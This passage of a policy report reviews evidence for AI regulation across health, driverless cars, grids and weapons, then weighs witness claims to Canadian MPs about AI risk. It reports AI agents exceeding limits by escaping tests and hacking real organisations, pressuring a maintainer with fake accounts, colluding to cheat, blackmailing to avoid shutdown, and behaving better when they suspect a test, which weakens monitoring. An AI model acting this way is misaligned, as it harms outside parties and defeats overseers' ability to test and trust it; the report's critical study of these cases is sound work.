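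A plan like this covers only the changes the company makes. A model can also get worse while its code stays the same, for example because a hospital buys different scanners or starts treating older patients. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) addressed this problem last September in its recommendations to the agency, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain. The commission, an expert body rather than a parliamentary committee, called for staged rollouts, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). It also wanted a clear process for manufacturers to report declines in a product's performance, and fines for those that break the law, according to the health technology site HTN. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations,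 according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It will be some time before they affect hospitals.

Some medical AI never goes through device approval. The American software company Epic supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on the records of about 27,700 patients in Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic later overhauled it. An independent test before launch would probably have caught the problem, because Wong's team found it using only ordinary hospital records.

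AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, are a newer example. Software that only writes notes often falls outside device rules in Canada, so patients depend on the buyer to check it. Ontario's Auditor General examined the province's purchase of AI scribes in May 2026. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the auditor wanted independent checks of suppliers' security documents, live demonstrations, formal tests for bias, and confirmation from clinicians that they had read each note before it entered the patient's record. The government said it had already acted on some of these points. The auditor will follow up after two years and again after five, when most clinics will probably be using quite different software.

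The same audit found that approved tools accounted for only about 6% of AI use across Ontario's public service, and unapproved generative AI websites for the other 94%. The C.D. Howe Institute adds that about 3% of staff had completed AI training. These figures cover civil servants in general, not doctors specifically, but they are a warning for regulators that plan to control AI by approving products, because staff can open a chatbot in a browser more easily than they can request an approved tool.

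Utah is trying to loosen physicians' oversight of AI prescribing in stages. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

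The number of patients in each stage limits how low an error rate it can establish. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no harmful mistakes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a harmful mistake, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.6%. That seems acceptable for acne creams, but a heart drug would need far longer stages. The weekly sample is also a weak check on rare errors. If one prescription in 200 was wrong and a physician looked at 20 a week, she would find a mistake about once every ten weeks.

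As Becker's describes them, Utah's stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, not on how many mistakes it has made. A better design would also return the AI to the previous stage if its errors exceeded a set rate. The pilot still has an advantage over Ontario's scribes, because a physician checks the AI's early decisions, which will show how many were wrong.

Parliamentarians have worried at least as much about medical AI that never reaches patients. On 26 November the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure* (2026) announced the findings of its inquiry into AI and personalised medicine. It said these technologies too often fail to move from pilots into use across the NHS, and named unclear accountability as one of the problems. This is compatible with the expert commission's call for closer monitoring, because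 a hospital manager who doesn't know who would be responsible if a model failed has good reason to leave it in the pilot stage.

### Waymo's crashes and California's freeways

More than 35,000 people die on American roads each year, so legislators who support driverless cars have a strong argument if the cars drive better than people. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the most evidence. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to a company analysis that Fortune covered in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

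Waymo's researchers have published a method that compares the crashes the company must report to the federal road safety regulator with a human crash rate estimated from police reports in the same areas. They adjust the human rate for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most, and for minor injuries that drivers never report to the police. The company has an interest in the result, but the regulator publishes the crash reports, so outsiders can check much of the work. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims instead of police reports, also found a very large reduction in injuries.

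The average human driver is fairly easy to outperform, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic brakes. A sober driver in a new car would also outperform that average, though probably not by 82%.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over Waymo's distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding human driver hit a line of stopped vehicles.

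On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

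The crash comparison and the freeway ban are compatible. The closure incident would not appear in an injury count because nobody was hurt, but a car that drives at speed into a work crew could kill several people. Waymo's published comparisons also covered only surface streets until recently, so regulators can learn little about freeways from its good record there. California was right to treat the two kinds of road separately, and it could do so because it controls where driverless cars may operate.

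Companies do not need federal approval before putting driving software on American roads. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. The federal regulator can investigate crashes and demand recalls, while each state decides whether and where driverless cars may run. A company can face a strict permit system in California and a much looser one elsewhere.

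At a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026, senators questioned executives from Waymo and Tesla. They asked about Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses in Texas, another failure that an injury count would not include. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of the remote workers who advise the company's cars are in the Philippines. No federal standard sets training or response times for such workers. The committee published no findings or recommendations.

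Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation before it can operate without a responsible human driver, and it must be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. Waymo's comparison with average drivers would not show whether its cars meet that standard. The government plans to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so for now the American approach has produced far more evidence.

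### AI on both sides of a power cut

Energy companies hope that AI will help them forecast demand, find faults and waste less power. Jayson Myers, who heads Next Generation Manufacturing Canada, an industry-led body that funds factory technology, told Canadian MPs that industrial AI can rapidly improve energy efficiency, output and quality by 30%. His evidence, in the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 031* (2026), came from 122 successful factory cases that a manufacturing consortium had selected, so it is of little use for judging AI in power grids. Myers was more cautious about adoption in general, saying that when consulting firms report that most industrial AI projects fail, the usual cause is poor data, missing skills or the lack of a plan, rather than the technology.

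Legislators have heard more about AI's risks to the grid than about its benefits. To cause a blackout, a hacker has to break into an electricity company's network, steal passwords, move from the office computers to the ones that control equipment, and learn how that equipment works. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks. AI can do much of this work faster and in many networks at once, so a small group can attempt what used to take a large team.

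In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each attack. The hackers broke into a few of the targets. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, which slowed the attackers down. This is one company's account of the misuse of its own product. The hackers aimed to steal information, whereas turning off a power station requires knowledge of specialised equipment that an AI may not have.

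Existing rules cover the grid's cybersecurity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, although these exclude most local distribution networks. For important control systems, operators must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 more days to install each patch or write a plan for reducing the risk.

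Those deadlines made more sense when attackers were slower. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, so hackers study patches to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. Suppose that takes them 30 days and a company installs the patch on day 70, the last day the rule allows. The company is exposed for 40 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for 69 days, even though it has followed the rule.

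Defenders can use the same AI to search their own software for flaws before anyone else does, and to check network records for signs of an intruder. But fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Some grid equipment stays in service for decades, and operators can't always restart it to install a patch. Defenders may therefore gain less from AI in a power station than in an office.

On 15 June 2026, Raquel Dancho, the Conservative vice-chair of Canada's Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, said experts had told her that an attack on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid in the middle of winter, was the most likely and immediate threat Canada faced (*Evidence, Number 045*, 2026). She asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, why his new national strategy had no section on cybersecurity, and asked him to identify any money in it specifically for cyber-defence or any programme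 to train people for it. She pointed out that the strategy's $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute was about 2% of the total, and that cyber-defence was not the institute's main job.

Solomon did not identify either. He said the separate defence industrial strategy included major investments in cybersecurity, and that government networks already had several layers of protection. He added that Canada had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a scheme that lets selected governments and organisations use the model to protect their systems. Dancho urged him to make cybersecurity a main pillar of any second version.

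Funding cyber-defence through the defence budget is reasonable, and a reader of the AI strategy alone would underestimate what Canada spends. But Solomon's answer on Mythos doesn't cover repairs. The model may find weaknesses in a utility's software, but the utility then needs engineers to fix them, which is why Dancho asked about training. An American company also decides who gets access to the model, which is hard to reconcile with Solomon's other argument, that Canada protects itself by controlling its own AI.

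In June, some British MPs backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require the government to publish a strategy assessing the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026). The bill would extend cybersecurity duties that already apply to operators such as energy companies to data centres and important IT suppliers, and require faster reports of serious incidents. In Washington, two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee heard evidence from Anthropic's Logan Graham in December 2025, a month after the company disclosed the Chinese campaign, but that hearing produced no report either.

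None of these rules covers an AI that runs part of the power grid and makes a bad decision when no hacker is involved. In the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 029* (2026), Ali Dehghantanha proposed monitoring AI after release, which would help here. Giuliani describes the monitor as a checkpoint between an application and the AI model behind it. On a power grid, it could block any command that would overload a line. Dehghantanha works with companies that secure AI systems, so he has an interest in the idea, but engineers have long put independent safety switches on industrial machinery for the same reason.

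Ukraine's grid operators restored power within hours in 2015 because they could drive to substations and work the switches by hand. A regulator that lets AI run more of the grid should make sure that enough people can still operate it manually.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon can search for and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Supporters of military AI expect it to help soldiers handle more information and react faster, and a country that fears a larger neighbour may see it as a substitute for troops. *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, a January 2025 report by the UK House of Commons Defence Committee, concluded that the Ministry of Defence was doing less with AI than its rhetoric suggested. The committee wanted the ministry to treat AI as a core part of defence instead of a novelty.

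Canada's Standing Committee on Industry and Technology discussed autonomous weapons only at its hearing on 23 March, when two MPs asked Yoshua Bengio about them. Dominique O'Rourke, a Liberal, asked how Canada could build ethics into military AI and still compete with countries that don't. Bengio said reliable AI could be a selling point for Canada. He called autonomous weapons "clearly a tricky situation", because a country at war, like Ukraine, may face an enemy that uses AI without restraint. He still thought democracies should not give up their values, and said his non-profit, LawZero, wanted to build AI that obeys the international laws of war.

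Gabriel Ste-Marie then asked what the ethical rules and treaties should be. He also asked about replacing public servants with AI, which left Bengio two minutes to answer both questions. Bengio said countries should work on countermeasures, and on institutions strong and transparent enough to prevent abuse. He did not say which weapons a treaty should ban or how much control a person must keep, and nobody had time to ask. Members who want to write about weapons in their report will have almost no material to use.

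Giuliani, who writes for a group that campaigns for a ban, offers a more definite standard. He draws on the idea of "meaningful human control", which the researchers Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed. Under this standard, a weapon should behave predictably, its operators should have information they can trust, someone should be able to stop it, and a person should answer for what it does. The third condition is hard to meet when a weapon needs only seconds to attack, because a stop button gives little control to an operator who has no time to understand the situation.

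The laws of war apply to military AI as they do to any other technology. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Canada and Britain have also joined a 1977 treaty that requires governments to review whether each new weapon would be legal to use. *The quiet militarization of Canadian AI*, an opinion piece on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, criticises LawZero for its enthusiasm for technology with both civilian and military uses. It also says Canada is militarising its AI industry in a regulatory void, with no legislation on AI or autonomous weapons, but "void" is too strong because these international rules apply.

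In practice these reviews are a weak safeguard for AI. Governments rarely publish them, so a parliament can't tell how a weapon performed in tests or whether the testers anticipated the conditions in which it would be used. A system that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, even if the officer in charge approves nearly everything it suggests. Baroness Antrobus described an American system that made 1,000 decisions an hour. Such cases matter most here, but legislators have no independent figures to check her account against.

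On 21 November 2026 the 128 countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons, and gave themselves two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that they settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Thoni expects the talks to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones countries could allow under restrictions.

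Midway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention's members decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia kept a treaty mandate out of the final text (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

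The same two countries could block a binding text in 2028. The others would then have to decide whether to go ahead without them, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those bans changed the behaviour of many armies but never bound the United States, Russia or China. The UN talks are therefore a poor reason for a legislature in Ottawa or London to delay its own rules on how much human control its forces must keep.

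### Do testing and counting make the difference?

| Sector | Testing before use | Counting failures | Best evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Strong for many diagnostic products, often absent for scribes and chatbots | Patchy | A large randomised trial in breast screening |
| Road transport (US) | No federal approval of driving software; some states require permits | Companies must report crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles, by Waymo's analysis |
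| Energy | Security rules for operators, with little that is specific to AI | Operators report serious incidents, mostly in confidence | Accounts of single attacks |
| Defence | Legal reviews, usually secret | No public count | Claims by politicians and officials |

The evidence supports recording how AI performs in use more clearly than it supports testing it beforehand. American driverless cars went on the road without federal approval of their software, but legislators know more about their safety than about that of any other AI discussed here, because companies have to report crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. In health care, the contrast between breast screening and the Epic sepsis model does favour testing before use, but both results came from independent researchers, not from the approval process. A product can pass a regulator's test and still do badly in a hospital unlike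 those where the company tested it.

Good information doesn't prove that the rules made anything safer. Waymo might have been just as careful without a duty to report, and a sector that hides its failures could still have few of them. But reporting does let officials match their response to the problem. California could bar Waymo from freeways but still allow it on city streets, whereas a defence minister with no figures can only keep a system in use or withdraw it.

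In its interim report in June, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology recommended that the Canadian government adopt a comprehensive AI law, with rigorous testing before deployment, graded by risk, and an independent regulator to enforce it. Such testing would help with products like the sepsis model. It would have done less about the cars in the construction closure, because testers can't stage every situation a driver will meet in 270 million miles, and it would do nothing about a hospital's new scanner. The committee also asked for a framework that can respond quickly to new technology. To do that, the regulator would need reports from hospitals, roads and power stations long after testing ended.

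## How likely and how severe are the dangers witnesses describe?

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so regulators have no record to study as they do with Waymo's crashes. Witnesses who warned Canadian MPs that AI could escape human control therefore relied on smaller incidents, a poll of researchers and forecasts. Nearly all of these have a real source, but MPs who heard them in five-minute statements could not tell how reliable each one was.

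### Four claims made to Canadian MPs

In March, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Claude Code had "planned and executed most of the sophisticated campaign" in which hackers stole Mexican government data. The claim comes from research that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published on 25 February. Gambit reported that an unknown user took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records can't each belong to a different living person.

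Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, which is good evidence that someone misused Claude. The size of the theft is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its systems, and the tax authority dismissed the report, according to SC Media. Public bodies have a reason to deny a breach, but Gambit also had a reason to publicise one, since it announced $61 million in funding the same day.

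Tessari L'Allié described the AI's share of the work roughly correctly. Claude ran 75% of the attack commands, according to Gadget Review's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies*. But according to a later Gambit report, the attacker combined manual techniques with automation (Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026)). The case is strong evidence that AI helps criminals, but because a person set the goals throughout, it is no evidence of loss of control.

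The Alibaba story comes from the developers themselves, who had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. Around the end of 2025, a research team linked to the company published a technical report on a coding agent called ROME. According to a short passage in the report, firewall alerts led staff to discover that the agent had diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to. Tessari L'Allié said the agent mined "for itself", but the report doesn't establish who would have received the coins. It also gives too little detail for outsiders to rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as an intruder on the same machines.

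Yoshua Bengio told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that in "a recent poll" 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. He didn't name the poll, but the figure closely matches *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. They invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and about 15% of those invited, 2,778 people, took part. They asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across several versions of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents answered 10% or more.

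If this is the poll Bengio meant, he reported the number fairly, and the question was about an even worse outcome than he suggested. But the poll was more than two years old, and the median answer was only 5%. The low response rate is a bigger problem. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to give such a high estimate, the share among everyone invited would be about 23% instead of 40%. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments and armies will react to it.

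Witnesses' forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people are harder to check because they describe different things. The forecasts below come from those two hearings and from the separate AI study by the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics.

| Witness | Forecast | Time from the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, December 2025 | Superintelligence could exist | By 2030, or sooner |
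| Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, March 2026 | AI that can do every economic task | 6 to 18 months |
| David Duvenaud, March 2026 | Models capable of patiently planning a takeover | 6 to 18 months |
| Yoshua Bengio, March 2026 | Human level on many reasoning and planning tests | About 5 years |

Leahy said only that superintelligence could be built by 2030, so his forecast would not be wrong if nobody has built it by then. Duvenaud added that he was not predicting a takeover within the period he gave, and he thought existing safety mechanisms were adequate "for now". Tessari L'Allié's forecast is easier to test. It ran from September 2026 to September 2027, and the first date passed without such a system. Bengio gave members the widest range, saying that expert opinion ran from two or three years to 10 or 20.

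Small changes in wording can move such forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. Although the milestones are similar, the combined forecasts gave an even chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. In a similar survey a year earlier, the first date had been 2060. A legislator who plans around any one of these years is relying on an unstable estimate.

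### What AI agents did in the tests of 2026

Stronger evidence emerged in the summer, after the Canadian committee had finished its hearings. OpenAI revealed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In early August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes, in one of which a model broke into a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

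That spring, a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering cybersecurity questions began using a secret internal message board to swap ideas about how to cheat. Staff didn't notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, and its account is more useful than most because it gives the number of runs. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time, and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment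 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The run caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across all models. If that total includes Mythos 5's 43 runs, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

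Nine in 43 is about 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute tested the model on a hacking task with the safeguards off. Most customers don't use it for hacking or without safeguards, so these figures don't apply to office work.

The model's reasons for attacking outsiders matter more than how often it did so. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

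Bengio had given MPs a theory of why AI might behave dangerously. Developers first train models to imitate people, who sometimes lie and don't want to die. They then train the models to achieve goals, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more power and can't be switched off. The UK incident fits part of this theory, since the model broke limits to get a task done. But testers had assigned the task, and the published findings don't show the model seeking power or survival. That difference may not matter to a company whose software an agent attacks, but it matters a great deal to the forecast of catastrophe, because an agent that overreaches on a task will usually stop when the task ends.

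### When the model suspects a test

Newer models have done much better at staying inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

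Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the reason could be improved training, or the models could be recognising that someone is testing them. Evidence for the second explanation has grown since. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

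A safety test is useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour outside it. For example, two models might each be tested 1,000 times and suspect a test in 960 of those runs. The first misbehaves 4% of the time regardless of what it suspects, while the second misbehaves every time it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. Both misbehave in 40 runs and get the same score, but in real use the second could misbehave 25 times as often. Nobody has evidence that Mythos 5.2 resembles the second model, but a low score can no longer rule that out.

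Looking only at the 40 unsuspicious runs would not help much. Even if all 40 went well, the true rate of misbehaviour could plausibly be about 7%, and those runs might be unusual in other ways.

The 96% figure also needs care, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and may behave the same even if it suspects a test. Suspicion could even make a model behave worse in tests than in real use, since Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the targets were simulated. For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

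An experiment on Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A fall that large is hard to attribute to chance. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative. It covers one task and one added line, which the author chose as the most "telling" of the prompt changes in an earlier post.

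Anthropic also measures awareness in its own audits, using tools that read a model's internal activity. Its graders judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change in those choices. A legislator would need to know both to interpret the 3.1%.

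If pre-release tests become less informative, developers have to rely more on monitoring agents as they work. A second AI often reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything dangerous. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

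### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics object first that the scariest results come from contrived situations. Bengio told MPs about an AI that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This happened in an experiment where researchers had invented a company, planted the compromising information and closed off the easier options. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Worried researchers can argue from this gap that tests understate the danger. But the 55% figure still comes from a story that experimenters wrote to produce a dramatic choice.

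Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the UK institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers cared about the animals, read human intentions into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield's group saw the same habits in work on AI. Witnesses gave MPs plenty of anecdotes, including one about a robot dog that rewrote its own code to disable an off switch, but rarely said how many times researchers had run each experiment or what happened in the other runs.

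The record of past forecasts gives sceptics another argument. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, the best trial of AI in breast screening still depends on radiologists, and a legislature that had followed his advice would have created a shortage of them.

Michael Geist asked the industry committee to avoid "panic-driven policies", though he did not dispute that AI is dangerous. His worry about haste applies most strongly here, where the evidence is thinnest and the proposed laws are strictest. Michael Barrett raised a related challenge in January at the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, where he asked Tessari L'Allié which evidence-based risks justified urgent federal action and how to keep fear from driving policy. Barrett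 then listed harms that people already suffer, including chatbots that counselled vulnerable people towards suicide, sexual deepfakes of children and fewer entry-level jobs for the young, and suggested that MPs might have to deal with those first.

Tessari L'Allié conceded that present harms don't in themselves justify mobilising the whole government. He said they matter mainly because of where they are heading, and argued that preparation has to start early because international agreements take years. He agreed with Barrett that Canada should update its criminal law on deepfakes and put duties on technology companies, and said that giving existing regulators more money could protect people faster than new laws.

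The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence than any testimony against the objection that the dangers are contrived. The models attacked real outside organisations, and nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK institute had designed a test in which they would do so. Sceptics can fairly reply that most of the known cases began with a hacking exercise, so they are good evidence about agents with hacking skills but weaker evidence about an AI that schedules hospital appointments.

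Tessari L'Allié told the industry committee that public incidents were very likely "just the tip of the iceberg", because governments can barely see what AI agents are doing. OpenAI went weeks without noticing the message board, which gives his claim some support. But missing evidence can't count as evidence of danger. If it did, no number of years without public incidents could reassure him. Requiring incidents to be reported along with hours of use would help both sides.

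Forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best model scored 50%. This error and Hinton's are both reasons to use wide ranges like Bengio's, but not to assume that progress will be slow.

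### Voting on a probability that experts dispute

If one expert tells a committee that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and another says it is 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.4%. Members could therefore change the combined estimate about sevenfold by choosing one method over the other.

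Legislators can work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. If a measure costs *C* a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost *L* by a fraction *f*, it is worthwhile when that chance is above *C*/(*fL*). For a hypothetical catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a duty to test models and report incidents that costs $100 million a year and cuts the chance by a tenth is worthwhile if the yearly chance is above 0.1%. A moratorium that costs $50 billion a year and cuts the chance by half is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is above 10%. A legislator who puts the yearly chance at 0.5% and one who puts it at 5% should both support the first measure and oppose the second, so they can vote without first settling their disagreement.

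Poll results have to be converted to annual probabilities before they can be compared with the threshold for testing and reporting. A 5% chance over a century is about 0.05% a year if the danger is spread evenly, which is below the threshold for a $1 trillion loss. But extinction would cost far more than that, and for a $10 trillion loss the threshold drops to 0.01%, which the same estimate exceeds.

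Weighing a danger by its probability and severity fails when the possible loss is large enough, because even a minute probability then justifies any law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will spread gradually as electricity did, wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of existential risk have no past cases or tested theory behind them. They are right that these estimates can't support a precise decision, but leaving the law as it is also relies on a guess that the danger is small. The sensible response is to favour measures that are justified even if the danger is unlikely and that a legislature can undo, and to require a much stronger case for a ban.

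Dominique O'Rourke asked Bengio whether regulation could be revised as more information arrived. He answered mostly that governments should move faster. A legislature could act quickly and still adapt by writing the next step into law in advance. An act might require only testing and reporting now, but let a regulator halt a type of agent if, for example, one broke into an outside system during ordinary commercial use. Members who disagree about how likely such an incident is can still agree on this trigger, because it depends on something observable. They would need to define it tightly, because developers will argue over whether an incident counts.

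### What would change minds

A sceptic should worry more if an agent with its normal safeguards on, doing work unrelated to hacking, resisted its operators for days to pursue a goal nobody had assigned. One well-documented case of this, with logs outsiders could examine, would be stronger evidence than many more blackmail stories. So would a finding that models misbehave more as they become more capable, in settings they can't distinguish from real use.

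Researchers should worry somewhat less if the opposite happened over several generations of models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox would be a good start if Mythos 5.2 were less aware of tests. Researchers could check whether test awareness explains the fall by comparing the model's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour on real customers' tasks, or by suppressing its internal signals of suspicion and rerunning the test. If the rate stayed near 3%, better training would be the likelier explanation.

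Gabriel Alfour told the ethics committee that his field also tracks how few people it takes to develop AI. That number is relevant to the fear that AI could start improving itself faster than anyone can supervise. If the number keeps falling while models improve as fast as before, the view that progress will level off will be the hardest to defend. If labs cut their research staff and progress slows, the forecasts given to MPs with the shortest timelines will look wrong well before 2030.

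## What national AI safety institutes can and cannot tell legislators

A parliamentary committee can't test a frontier model itself, and the company that built the model has a reason to make the results look good. AI safety institutes can partly fill this gap, because they employ people who know how to attack and measure models and they have nothing to sell. But an institute can test only what a developer lets it see, and legislators can read only what the institute's government lets it publish, as American legislators found in 2026.

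### From access to publication

In August 2024 Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to its major new models before and after release. That autumn it let the US and British institutes test an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, and the two countries published an unusually full account of this early test.

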